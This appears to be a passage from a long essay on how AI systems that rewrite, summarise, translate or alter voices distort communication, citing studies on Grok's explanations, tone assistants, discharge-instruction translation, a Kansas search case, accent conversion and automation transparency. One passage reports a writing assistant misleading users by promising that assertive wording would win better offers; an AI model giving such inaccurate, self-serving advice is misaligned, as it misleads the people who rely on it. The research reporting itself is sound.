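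The second assumption matters a great deal, because a reader who knew the rule in the worked example could subtract 0.08 from 0.53, divide by 0.9 and recover the writer's true opinion of 0.5. This filter destroys no information in Blackwell's sense, and the whole shift comes from readers who don't know about it or don't correct for it. Real rewriting is harder to undo, because the same post can produce many different rewrites and readers rarely know who used AI.

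For more than two years, until 2026, LinkedIn offered a tool for improving posts, so the set-up is realistic. Nobody has yet measured whether such a tool changed people's opinions on a real platform.

### One line in a prompt

A platform can also change how people read a post by explaining it to them. On X, users can press the "Explain this post" button to get context from Grok, the company's AI model. The post stays on the screen, so Grok is an adviser to people who read both the post and the explanation, and an intermediary for people who rely on the explanation.

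X has published the prompt behind the button, which let Tsirtsis and colleagues test it. They selected 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts and asked Grok to explain each one five times, with three claims per explanation. Another AI model, GPT-5.4, then classified the 1,170 claims. Of the claims about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated measurements, the researchers estimated that Grok's claims supported pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones.

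They then removed each of the prompt's four guidelines in turn. One asks for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" ("based" is slang for unafraid of being unpopular). Including this guideline widened the gap by about 20 points, and without it the gap was not statistically significant.

The line doesn't mention abortion, and it also tells Grok to remain objective. A reader might have guessed that the prompt would have political effects, but could hardly have predicted their size or that they would favour the pro-life side. Publishing a prompt is therefore most useful when outsiders can also run it.

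The audit covers only posts from 2016 on one topic. The researchers also sent the prompt to Grok through xAI's programming interface instead of pressing the live button. That is close to what users see, but X could process requests differently on its own site.

### When tone changes the outcome

These studies measure how messages change, but senders also care whether a new tone will get them what they want. In *AI-based writing assistants for emotional tone* (Hagedorn, Klinger and Sassenberg, 2026), 1,532 people imagined negotiating the price, warranty and delivery time of a bicycle repair, and wrote one sentence to the shop. An assistant then told them to sound either friendlier, to make a good impression, or more assertive, to get a better offer. Slightly fewer than half chose to change their message, and they reworded it themselves.

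Another 408 people read messages from the shop's point of view, without knowing an assistant had been involved. On a nine-point scale, their willingness to work with the customer again rose from about 3.8 for the original messages to 4.6 for the friendlier revisions. The assertive revisions backfired, lowering readers' willingness to make concessions from 5.2 to 4.7 when AI had tailored the advice to the message, and to 4.2 when the advice was generic.

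This conflicts with earlier experiments in which people conceded more to angry opponents. Hagedorn and colleagues suggest that readers may have found the anger inappropriate or, since they didn't need to reach a deal, may not have tried to work out what it meant. An owner who could lose a real sale might pay more attention to a tough message.

The result is mildly encouraging for people who use AI to sound friendlier, but less encouraging for their readers. The shop's opinion of a customer depended partly on which advice the customer happened to receive, and that advice had nothing to do with how pleasant he is to deal with. The assistant also misled the customers who followed its assertive advice, by promising them a better chance of a good offer.

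### Calmer words in a dispute

The case for rewording is strongest when hostility stops people from listening to each other. *LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) describes an experimental platform for small legal disputes, such as those over debts and consumer purchases, for which court is often too slow, expensive and stressful. On an existing online platform in Quebec, 70% of cases settle, most of them through negotiation without a mediator, which could end if one side sends a furious message.

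LLMediator scans each message for inflammatory words. If it finds any, GPT-4 suggests a less confrontational version with the same content. The sender can send the suggestion, edit it or send the original. Westermann and colleagues considered sending the new version straight to the other side, but rejected this so that users would keep control of what they say.

Their own examples show why that control is needed. A tenant writes that he reported a water leak weeks ago, that the landlord did nothing, and that he will take the landlord to court unless the leak is fixed. The suggested version mentions the earlier report and expresses hope for a solution "before considering legal action". It omits the fact that the landlord did nothing and turns the threat into a remote possibility. In another example, the writer ends a friendship over an unpaid $1,000 loan, but the suggested version begins its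 appeal for a settlement with "As friends".

The rewording in the third example could affect the outcome of the dispute. A man says he told his neighbour on 3 April about a tree hanging over his lawn, and cut it down on the 15th because nothing had changed. In the suggested version, he "noticed" the tree on 3 April. The polite version leaves unclear whether he warned his neighbour before cutting down the tree, which may be what the two sides disagree about.

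A careful sender would catch these changes, and someone with money at stake may well be more careful than Röttger and colleagues' participants, who rarely edited anything. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one might get the facts right. Westermann and colleagues report only an initial qualitative evaluation, though, which doesn't establish whether calmer wording leads to more settlements.

A different kind of rewording has better evidence of benefits. Scimex's *Generative AI could help climate sceptics engage with real climate science* reports experiments in which AI subtly changed news headlines to provoke less disagreement while keeping the facts. This led people to bookmark and upvote more climate stories, with the strongest effect among the most sceptical. Those who engaged with the stories also moved towards the scientific consensus. Readers lose little here because the headline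 leads to the full article.

Hasan, Soumik and Shahid (2026), in *From Notepad AI to Social Media*, make a riskier proposal, which is to detect toxic comments and show people only a gentler version. The sender would have no choice about the rewriting, and the reader would not see the original. They had a small Microsoft model rewrite about 30,000 hateful or toxic texts in formal, casual, inspirational and humorous styles. A classifier detected a different emotion after rewriting in 57% to 76% of cases, depending on the style and the dataset, and the change was often from anger or sadness to something more positive.

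Hasan and colleagues treat this as reducing harm while preserving meaning, but they measured only the change in emotion. One of their datasets includes threats. A cheerful version of a threat would spare the recipient distress, but she may then not call the police. Covering the comment with a warning that it contains a threat would protect her from the wording without hiding the danger.

### Counting anger in text

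Researchers and companies often measure public feeling by running software over thousands of messages. AI rewriting can distort these measurements even if every writer is happy with their message. ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions* describes a 2025 study by Wang, Eshghi and colleagues, who had AI models rephrase 50,000 tweets about climate change. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the researchers scored the originals and GPT-4's versions with VADER, a standard sentiment-measuring tool. Both positive and negative tweets became more neutral, even when the researchers told the AI to preserve the original sentiment.

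Amazon reviews showed a similar effect. When the researchers used the rephrased tweets to repeat earlier studies of public feeling about climate change, they got noticeably different results.

The analyst who counts angry calls would have the same problem with emails. If more customers start using tools that rewrite their messages just as a defective batch of products reaches them, her count may not rise. Unlike with phone calls, the company can't keep the originals, because the customer's own software changes the email before he sends it.

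Wang and colleagues propose training a model to estimate the original sentiment from the rephrased text, and ScienceBlog reports that this worked in tests. The method could help the analyst, who needs a reliable total more than a correct reading of each email. But she would have to know roughly how many customers use AI, and one correction may not suit every kind of text. *CLEAR* (2025), which examined how language models rewrite arguments, found that sentiment became much more positive in a set of short German texts, while sentiment polarity decreased in all the English ones.

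### Summaries that are true but tilted

A summary has to leave things out, so it can mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose an AI system summarises 100 customer emails for a manager as "Most customers are asking about late refunds." If three of the emails mention a burning smell from a boiler, the manager has lost the only information that would have changed what she did that day, yet checking the summary against the emails would reveal no error because the sentence is accurate.

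People also write slanted summaries. *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* examined all six assessment reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science. Scientists and governments condense each technical summary into a shorter one for policymakers, and newspapers then report on it. The study used language models to score about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from the reports and ten large American and British news outlets.

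At both stages, the shorter version leaned towards the more severe end of the evidence while staying within the ranges that the scientists had accepted. It did so mainly by emphasising the higher figures in those ranges, and to a lesser extent by making the findings sound more certain. For example, if a report gives a range of 2 to 4 degrees, a writer can mention only "up to 4 degrees" without saying anything false.

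A fair comparison for an AI summary is therefore the summary a busy person would have written, or no summary if nobody had time to write one, rather than a perfectly neutral human summary. A manager who would otherwise have read five of the 100 emails may well be better off with the AI's summary, particularly if she asks the AI to list every safety problem, however rare.

Losses can compound when several AIs handle a message in turn. A customer's AI may polish his complaint, the company's may summarise it, and a third system may condense that summary into a weekly report. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) tested repeated rephrasing on 30 news articles, with models instructed to preserve the full meaning each time. The text drifted rapidly from the original, and furthest when three different models took part. Some of these chains ran to more than 100 steps, far more than a complaint is likely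 to pass through. But a complaint can lose a lot in three steps if the first removes the customer's anger, the second leaves out that this was his third request, and the third counts him among people asking about refunds.

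## Translation and accent conversion

A manager who distrusts an AI summary of her customers' emails can check it against the emails. Someone who distrusts an AI translation usually can't do the same, because she doesn't understand the original. If a doctor who reads only English has her instructions translated for a patient who reads only Chinese, neither of them can tell whether the two versions match.

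Without machine translation, patients who don't read English often get no written instructions they can understand. *Unveiling the gaps*, an observational study of emergency-department discharges, found that patients who preferred a language other than English received written instructions in that language 55% of the time, compared with 99% for English speakers. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that put the figure at 8%. For these patients, a translation with mistakes may still be much better than instructions in English.

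### What translation can lose

Much of the risk in translation comes from errors in small words. If the "not" is dropped from "Do not take aspirin", the sentence is still fluent, and a patient would have no reason to suspect a mistake. A dose can change too, because the English word "once", left untranslated on a Spanish label, means "eleven". Sometimes a translation omits a whole instruction. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a care plan whose translation kept "I do not feel good" but left out the next sentence, about which medicines to take.

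The damage is less obvious when a translation drops a hedge. If a witness says "I think it was Tuesday" and the translation leaves out "I think", she sounds certain, and she will look like a liar if it turns out it was Wednesday.

Languages also differ in the distinctions they mark. Spanish has a familiar *tú* and a polite *usted*, while English has only "you". When a system translates a Spanish speaker's message into English, the reader can't see which form he chose. When it translates from English into Spanish, it has to pick one. Unless the English contains a clue, the system is guessing, so its choice isn't evidence of how much the writer respects the reader. She will probably read it as the writer's choice anyway, and may feel slighted by a *tú* from a doctor who had only "you" to use in English.

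Translation can also remove ambiguity. When a sentence has two possible meanings, the system often translates only the more likely one. Someone reading the translation then doesn't know to ask which meaning the writer intended, as a careful reader of the original might have.

### Translated speech

Translation is moving into live phone calls. Salivio (2026), in *Zendesk adds real-time voice translation for contact centres*, reports that the customer-service software company Zendesk has begun offering some clients two-way translation, so that a caller and an operator can each speak their own language.

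A traditional speech translation system chains three programs. A speech recogniser turns the caller's voice into text, a translation model translates that text into the operator's language, and a synthesiser reads the result aloud. The first step loses most of the caller's prosody, because ordinary text doesn't record pitch, loudness or a trembling voice. Punctuation preserves a little of it, such as the difference between "You took both tablets?" and "You took both tablets." The synthesiser then generates new prosody from the translated text alone.

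The chain can also hide recognition errors. If the recogniser transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the later programs turn the mistake into a clear, well-pronounced sentence. A person listening to the caller directly might have been unsure and asked him to repeat it.

An operator on such a line is in much the same position as one whose software softens every angry voice. She knows she is hearing a translation, but she may not realise that the calm tone comes from the synthesiser. In the call-centre example, taking such a tone at face value was worse than hearing no tone at all. The delay also disrupts another clue to anger, the timing of the speakers' turns.

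Direct speech-to-speech systems can keep more of how a speaker sounds than systems that chain together transcription, translation and speech synthesis. Google's Translatotron, presented in 2019, converted speech in one language into speech in another without going through text, and could carry over the speaker's voice. Meta's SeamlessExpressive, from 2023, aimed to preserve the speed of speech, the pauses and the vocal style as well. This helps an operator who needs to know that a caller is frightened. But languages use intonation and rhythm differently, and a pattern that sounds neutral in one can sound curt in another, so a faithful copy of the caller's speech pattern can still mislead. Chained systems also produce a transcript at each step, which helps anyone who later needs to trace the source of a mistake.

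The original audio is the best evidence of whether a mistake came from the customer or the translation software. According to Salivio, Zendesk lets administrators keep the original audio, the translated audio or both. If a company keeps only the translation, even a bilingual reviewer can't tell where the mistake came from.

### Discharge instructions

Hospital discharge instructions are a hard test of machine translation because patients have to act on them alone. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) used the Google Translate of the time to translate 20 common instructions into seven languages. Twenty bilingual volunteers then explained in English what each translation meant. The translations kept the original meaning in 82.5% of cases overall, but in 94% for Spanish and only 55% for Armenian.

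One Armenian translation replaced "ibuprofen" with "anti-tank missile" in instructions for patients with pain. Patients will know that this is a mistake, so it is less dangerous than it sounds. A worse error turned Coumadin, a blood thinner, into "soybean" in Chinese. A patient who reads that his soybean level is too high may well stop eating soy and keep taking the Coumadin.

Martos and colleagues ran a larger comparison with 34 real instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital, which they divided into 148 sections. An AI system and professional translators each translated all of them into four languages. Other professional translators then graded the results without knowing which were which. The table gives the share with an error serious enough to harm the patient, impair care or delay it:

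| | AI, sections | Professional, sections | AI, whole instructions | Professional, whole instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The professionals did worse than one might expect, making serious errors in more than half of the Chinese instructions. The AI matched them section by section in Spanish but did much worse than they did in the other languages.

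These figures help show when AI translation is better than none. Suppose a patient with no readable instructions suffers a loss of 1, a patient with a correct translation suffers 0, and a patient with a seriously flawed one suffers *h*. The AI is better than nothing on average as long as *h* is less than 1 divided by the share of flawed instructions. That limit is 4.25 for Spanish but 1.03 for Somali, so for Somali speakers the AI does harm on average if a flawed translation is even slightly worse than none. The calculation is crude, because a sheet with one bad line can still be useful, but the Somali instructions had an average of four flawed sections each, out of four or five.

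The hospital had chosen Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a specialised translation model, over a large language model, partly because its staff worried that a language model would make things up. That worry may have been misplaced. Wu and colleagues tested the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate on four short instructions in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Professional medical translators found potentially harmful errors from Copilot and Google Translate, mostly in abbreviations and explanations of the diagnosis, and none from ChatGPT-4. But ChatGPT-4 produced only 12 translations, and a system that makes a harmful error in a fifth of its translations would still have about a 7% chance of making none in 12.

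*Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpretation in healthcare, describes a 2025 evaluation in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate each translated more than 90% of sentences correctly in Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, about 89% of ChatGPT-4's sentences and 80% of Google Translate's were correct.

These systems are all old, and current models probably make fewer mistakes. I expect the differences between languages to shrink more slowly than the average error rate, because a language like Somali has much less text to learn from. A hospital therefore shouldn't rely on a good result in Spanish when it buys a system for its Somali patients.

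### Can the doctor tell?

A doctor who reads no Chinese can still look for indirect signs that a Chinese translation is wrong. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested two such signs with 65 physicians. Each physician saw 28 sentences from real discharge instructions alongside Google Translate's Chinese translations, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. The researchers deliberately included many sentences that were likely to be mistranslated.

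The physicians first judged the translations with no help, then again with one of two aids. Thirty saw an automatic quality estimate, which rated each translation as consistent with the original, as keeping most of its meaning, or as keeping only some. The other 35 saw a back-translation, in which Google Translate translated the Chinese back into English.

Back-translation was much better than quality estimates at exposing dangerous errors. One sentence told the patient to take two antibiotics, and its translation carried a high clinical risk. Of the physicians who saw the back-translation, 94% correctly held the translation back, compared with 53% of those who saw the quality estimate. For a sentence about surgeons draining the patient's knee, the figures were 91% and 37%. This was partly because the quality estimates were too favorable to risky translations. Bilingual physicians had judged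 nine of the translations at least moderately risky, and the software rated seven of those nine as keeping all or most of the meaning.

Yet on a score that combines accuracy with confidence, physicians improved with the quality estimate but not with back-translation. Back-translation helped them reject bad translations, but they did worse than the other group at accepting good ones. This is probably because translating back into English adds errors, so a good Chinese sentence can come back as clumsy English. Translating back can also correct an error and so hide it. Which aid is better depends on what happens to a patient whose doctor withholds a good translation. Back-translation is clearly safer if an interpreter can step in, but false alarms matter much more if the patient goes home with no translation.

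*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) describes a similar test with 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish. They had to decide whether 20 translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour. Half the translations were unsafe, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The most useful aid was a table of questions about the English text, with answers drawn from the original in one column and from a back-translation in the other. With it, participants made the right decision 77% of the time, compared with 72% for back-translation alone, 69% for a language model's explanation of the translation's quality, and 65% for highlighted errors.

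Participants rated the explanation and the table equally helpful, but the explanation led them to change a correct decision to a wrong one in 13% of cases, compared with 8% for the table. With every aid except the explanation, they were significantly better at confirming good translations than at catching bad ones.

Patients have even less information for judging a translation. *Beyond translation* notes that they often find even imperfect AI interpretation reassuring, while clinicians worry about errors and lost nuance. This reassurance has some value, but it doesn't show that the translation is accurate.

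### What US hospitals must do

US rules address the problem by requiring a person who can read both versions. *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR), a federal regulation, requires health programmes that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator review a machine translation when the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Most discharge instructions would meet at least one of these conditions.

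A federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation in October 2025, but according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the ruling affects only provisions on gender identity and the rest remains in force. The requirement for human review was still in the published text on 20 July 2026. Three days later, HHS (2026), the US health department, announced the end of "disparate-impact liability" under Title VI, an older civil-rights law. This liability had covered policies that harm one group more than others without intent to discriminate. The change doesn't repeal the translation rule, but it may weaken a second legal basis for challenging poor language services, because these more often result from neglect than hostility.

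The rule also fits written text better than speech. According to Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements*, the department describes machine translation as text-based. Nobody can review a live conversation before the patient hears it. For speech, the regulation requires hospitals to offer a qualified interpreter whenever a patient needs interpretation.

Time is the main obstacle to compliance. Martos and colleagues say a professional translation can arrive within two hours in exceptional cases but more commonly takes several days, and a patient leaving the emergency department at midnight can't wait that long. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* says that clinicians often informally use tools such as Google Translate, which their hospitals can't audit. It suggests that hospitals run a language model themselves, which would at least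 let them check afterwards what patients received.

### A search on the roadside

At about 3 a.m. on 21 September 2017, a Kansas state trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke very limited English. The trooper spoke no Spanish, so he typed his questions into Google Translate on a laptop and Cruz-Zamora read the translations. The trooper asked to search the car, took the answer as a yes and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. In *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the US District Court for the District of Kansas had to decide whether Cruz-Zamora had really consented.

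The trooper testified that he had typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car". Google Translate rendered the first version as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" and translated that back into English as "Can I find the car?" The English word "search" can mean looking through something or looking for it, and the software used the wrong sense. One of the two professional interpreters who testified counted nine times that the driver said he didn't understand.

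The trooper had no way to check the Spanish, but he felt that the driver's answers were "appropriate" to his questions. People routinely rely on this test when they talk through a translation program. It works quite well for questions about where someone is going, but it is nearly useless for yes-or-no questions, because "yes" is an appropriate answer to almost any of them. The patrol car's camera recorded what the driver said, but there was no record of what the trooper typed or what appeared on the screen. The court could not establish which question the driver had answered, and it excluded the drugs from evidence.

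The government argued that the trooper had relied on the software in good faith. It cited a Texas case, *Salas Antuna*, in which another officer had used almost the same Spanish words and the court had accepted the search. But that officer had first asked in English while pointing to his eyes and the car's boot, and the driver had opened the boot, which showed that he understood, however bad the translation was. The Kansas court accepted that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or destination, but not to obtain consent to a search that would otherwise be illegal.

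Asylum cases are more exposed to small errors because officials look for inconsistencies between accounts. *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (Andrew Deck, Rest of World, 2023) describes a Pashto-speaking woman who had said in interviews that she went through an event alone. Her written statement seemed to mention other people, and a US court rejected her claim because of the discrepancy. A translator later found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we". The sentence was fluent and plausible, so the judge had no reason to suspect the software. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that an applicant can lose her credibility through a mistake in a language she can't read.

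### Changing the worker's accent

In call centres, accent conversion alters a worker's voice before the customer hears it. Bloomberg reported in February 2025 that Teleperformance, a French call-centre company, was using software from the American start-up Sanas to soften the accents of its staff in India.

In a typical design, the software analyses short slices of the worker's speech and estimates which sounds she is making. It separately captures the qualities that make her voice recognisable, such as pitch and timbre. It then generates new audio with the same words in roughly the same voice, but pronounced in another accent. It has to do all this within a fraction of a second, so it must interpret unclear sounds with little of the sentence available.

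Teleperformance told Bloomberg that the software makes customers more satisfied and calls shorter. The company has invested in Sanas, so it has a financial interest in its success, and neither result shows that customers understand more. Murray Munro and Tracey Derwing found in the 1990s that listeners can often transcribe strongly accented speech perfectly. A fair test would compare how often customers get the facts right with and without the software.

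Accent conversion may benefit workers even where customers already understand them well. Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar reported in 2010 that people were less inclined to believe trivia statements from speakers with foreign accents, even when the speakers were only passing on someone else's message. Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Kiran Mirchandani's *Phone Clones* (2012), based on interviews with Indian call-centre workers, describes how they worked to adapt their speech and manner to Western customers, some of whom abused them for being foreign. Software that took over part of this effort would reduce their emotional labour.

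The objection to accent conversion is that it changes the worker to suit the customer's prejudice. A 2022 SFGATE headline called Sanas a start-up that "wants to make the world sound whiter". Both views can be right, since an operator may be glad of a quieter shift and still resent the implication that her own voice wasn't good enough. Much depends on whether she can switch the software off without hurting her performance figures.

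On most calls, accent conversion removes little information that the customer should use. An operator's accent doesn't show whether she can process a refund, and a customer who thinks it does will judge her better without it. He also loses a clue to where she is, which could matter if he cares which country his data goes to, but an accent is a poor clue to that and he would do better to ask.

Mistakes by accent-conversion software are a bigger concern. A customer who can't make out a number through the operator's accent will ask her to repeat it. If the software gets the number wrong, he hears the wrong number in a clear, familiar accent and writes it down. The same might happen with translated speech. These risks are inferred from how such systems work and are not measured results.

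The worker doesn't hear the voice that reaches the customer. If the customer sounds puzzled, she can't tell whether she explained something badly or the software garbled it. If he is friendly, she doesn't know whether he would have been friendly if he had heard her own voice. Her employer may see fewer complaints about foreign operators and conclude that customers have become more tolerant.

### What an interpreter can do

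In the Kansas case, the government pointed out that someone who speaks no Spanish can't judge the accuracy of any interpretation, whether from Google or a live interpreter. This is true, and the professionals' error rates in the Seattle study show that it matters. Interpreters also get tired. *Built to assist, not replace* (Antonyan, 2026), a promotional article about a support tool for interpreters, cites research suggesting that they spend most of an assignment near the limit of their mental capacity and become less accurate as the load rises.

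But an interpreter, unlike the trooper's laptop, could have asked him whether he wanted to look for the car or look inside it. When the driver kept saying that he didn't understand, she could have stopped and told the trooper. She could also have testified about which words she used. Interpreters know, at least some of the time, when they are unsure, and professional rules require court interpreters to correct errors they discover.

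An AI system could do some of this. A language model can list the possible meanings of an ambiguous sentence or ask the speaker which one he means, and a translation tool could easily record every question. It is less certain that people would use its warnings well, since participants in Ki and colleagues' experiment sometimes abandoned correct decisions after reading a model's explanation. That model was Meta's Llama 3, and a newer one would probably explain errors more accurately.

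Taira and colleagues recommend that the doctor give the patient the English instructions and have an interpreter go through them aloud. The patient then explains in his own words what he is going to do. If he says he will stop eating soybeans, the doctor learns of the misunderstanding before the patient goes home. This method requires neither reliable machine translation nor a bilingual doctor. Hospitals with few interpreters could use machine translation for the routine parts of the instructions and save the interpreter for medication changes and the signs that mean the patient should return.

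## What transparency about a filter can restore

A hospital could print "translated by computer" at the top of a patient's discharge instructions. The patient whose blood thinner had been mistranslated as "soybean" would have had a reason to be careful, but he wouldn't have known which word was wrong. A mark beside the doubtful word might have shown him, and if the hospital had included the English original, anyone who could read it could have found the error. People call all of these measures transparency, but some help the reader much more than others.

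### Four kinds of transparency

Suppose that the call centre's software softens every angry voice, and the operator has just heard a calm one.

A notice that the line alters some voices gives the listener a reason to doubt that a caller who sounds calm is calm. But she has to guess what share of angry voices the software softens, so she doesn't know how much to doubt it or whether she should escalate.

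If a call-center agent is told how software changes callers' voices, she no longer has to guess what it does, but she may still be unable to tell who is angry. When the software makes angry callers sound only somewhat less angry, the description can restore everything, because she can lower her threshold for escalating a call to match. When it makes angry and calm callers sound identical, no description will help her tell them apart, so she escalates every call.

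If the filter reliably marks each call it alters, the call handler can tell when a caller is shouting and escalate the call without having to hear the shouting.

Access to the original lets a listener hear the speaker's real voice. It can also restore things that nobody thought to mark, such as slurred speech, or a smoke alarm that the software removed as background noise.

| What the operator has | Average loss per call |
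|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 |
| A notice that the line alters some voices | 1.00 or 1.20, depending on her guess |
| A description of the rule | 1.00 |
| A reliable mark on each softened call | 0.66 |
| The original, played on every call | 0.66 plus the cost of listening |

A company can honestly claim to be transparent after doing any one of these things. The cheapest is the notice, which may achieve nothing.

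### Filtering comes first

Research on how people work with automation helps explain why filters are hard to supervise. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. In the call centre, software could change what the operator hears, estimate the chance of a severe fault, recommend an escalation, or transfer the call itself. The machine can do a little or a lot of the work at each stage. A system that highlights some of the incoming information does a moderate amount of the first stage, and the user can still see the rest. A system that filters does more, because it determines which information reaches the user.

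SoftVoice arguably goes through all four stages internally, since it picks up a voice, rates how aggressive it sounds, selects an alteration and applies it. But for the operator's decision about the refund, all of this happens at the first stage. She still analyses the information and makes the decision, so she may feel fully in charge.

A listener can check a bad recommendation that software makes later against the caller's voice, but if the software has altered the voice itself, she may never know there was something to question.

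Experiments have generally found that people cope worst with a failure when the automation chose actions for them, and better when it only gathered or analysed information. This seems to favour filters, but in many of these experiments the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand, so they knew something had gone wrong. A voice filter that softens the wrong caller keeps working as normal. Jamieson and Skraaning also accept that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The four stages help locate what a filter does, but they don't predict how much harm it will cause.

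### Out of the loop

People who supervise an automated system are often slow to take over when it fails. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Its possible causes include lost skills, lapses in vigilance, too much trust in the machine, and changes in the feedback people get from their work.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) used a navigation task in which an expert system helped people decide. Its role ranged from none, with people deciding alone, to full control, with the system deciding and acting without them. In between, it made suggestions, acted with the person's agreement, or acted unless the person objected. When the system failed, slower decisions were associated with poorer situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on, what it implies and what is likely to happen next. People who had kept more control lost less awareness, most likely because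 they had been actively working things out while the others passively received answers.

An operator with a voice filter is still active in most respects, because she talks to callers and solves their problems, but she stops practising how to judge tone. After a year of softened voices, she may be worse at telling a frightened caller from a rude one, and she will have to do so with unfiltered voices if the software fails. This is an inference from a navigation task, but it suggests a limit to all four kinds of transparency, because knowing about the filter doesn't keep her in practice. Regular shifts without the filter would, but they would also expose her to shouting.

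### Explaining what the automation is doing

The best-known framework for making automation understandable applies the concept of situation awareness to the machine itself. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, sets out three levels of information that a system can give its user. The first level covers the system's current actions and goals, the second adds the reasons for them, and the third adds its predictions and their uncertainty.

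A voice filter could provide all three levels. Its display might show that it is flattening the caller's pitch, that it is doing so because it has classified him as angry, and that about one in five such classifications is wrong. The operator would then know more about the software than about the caller. Because the framework concerns how the automation behaves, a filter could satisfy it without ever letting the operator hear the original voice.

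It is also unclear how much such explanations help. Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies in a meta-analysis and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This is weak evidence that it doesn't, because ten studies are few for averaging forms of transparency that range from a coloured icon to a paragraph of reasoning. Other reviews have found that people given more information about a system are better at following its good advice and rejecting its bad advice, without feeling more burdened or taking longer.

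Van de Merwe's *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* tested transparency in systems that steer ships away from collisions. Transparency affected people's awareness and performance but not their mental workload. The workload finding is fairly reassuring, since an obvious objection to giving people more information is that they are already overloaded.

Trust is more of a worry. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested the three-level framework with a simulated robot that accompanies soldiers. Trust rose in one group, but awareness and workload did not differ significantly. The result doesn't show that the extra trust was misplaced. But if an explanation makes people trust a system more without helping them understand the situation, they will also trust it more when it is wrong. Ki and colleagues' translation experiment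 is consistent with this concern, because people sometimes abandoned correct decisions after reading a model's explanations.

Two recent experiments suggest when the extra information is useful. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) found that transparency improved performance only when the system also recommended a decision. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control* (2025) found that transparency made people's use of automation more accurate only if they were good at controlling their attention. These results suggest that a panel of technical details on an operator's screen may not help much. She is already listening to a caller and typing, so she has little attention to spare, and a detail like "pitch variation reduced by 40%" doesn't tell her what to do. A mark that reads "caller angry, consider escalating" is more likely to help.

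### Dimming or hiding

Designers can often reduce clutter without removing anything. In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (2005), St John, Smallman and colleagues had 27 experienced US Navy users watch a crowded airspace in a simulated air-defence task and respond to threatening aircraft. An algorithm continuously rated the threat from each aircraft and dimmed the symbols of those with lower ratings.

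Users' responses to threatening aircraft were 25% more timely with the dimmed display than with an ordinary one, and the benefit was greatest for threats towards the edges of the screen. The dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be serious threats. They kept spot-checking the dimmed aircraft rather than simply accepting the algorithm's ratings. Of the 27 users, 25 preferred the dimmed display.

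This is about as good a result as anyone could hope for from a filter. The study compared dimming with an undimmed display, so it doesn't establish that dimming is better than removal. But the spot-checks probably depended on the aircraft being dimmed rather than removed, because a user can check a dimmed aircraft at a glance. If the algorithm had removed it, the user would have had to remember that hidden aircraft existed, decide to look for them and open another display, all while tracking the visible ones.

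St John also describes an applied task in which people overestimated how well they would notice changes on their own and underestimated how much automatic marking would help them. This is a problem for anyone who designs a filter by asking users what they want. An operator may sincerely say that she would notice if a caller's voice sounded odd, and turn down a mark that would have helped her.

Highlighting has its own drawback, because it draws attention away from whatever isn't highlighted. Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and Jacob Seagull reported in 1999 that cues pointing to expected targets helped people find those targets but made them more likely to overlook unexpected ones. Marking angry calls could likewise lead an operator to neglect a quiet caller reporting a gas leak. The operator can still hear that caller, though, and so has a chance to correct the mistake.

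The harm done by wrong automation also depends on how far it goes beyond the evidence. In 2001 Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested pilots in simulated icing, some with a display that showed where ice was forming and others with one that told them what to do about it. Accurate information helped, but inaccurate information left pilots worse off than having no aid, especially when the display gave commands. Those pilots could still feel how the aircraft was handling, whereas an operator who hears only the softened voice has no other way to judge the caller's tone.

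Dimming has no exact equivalent for a voice, because the operator can't listen to two versions of the same sentence at once. A small meter showing how loud and agitated the original is would come close, since she could glance at it while listening to the softer version. It would need to be where she would notice it, because call-handlers in Copenhagen overlooked callers' worry ratings.

### Too many alarms

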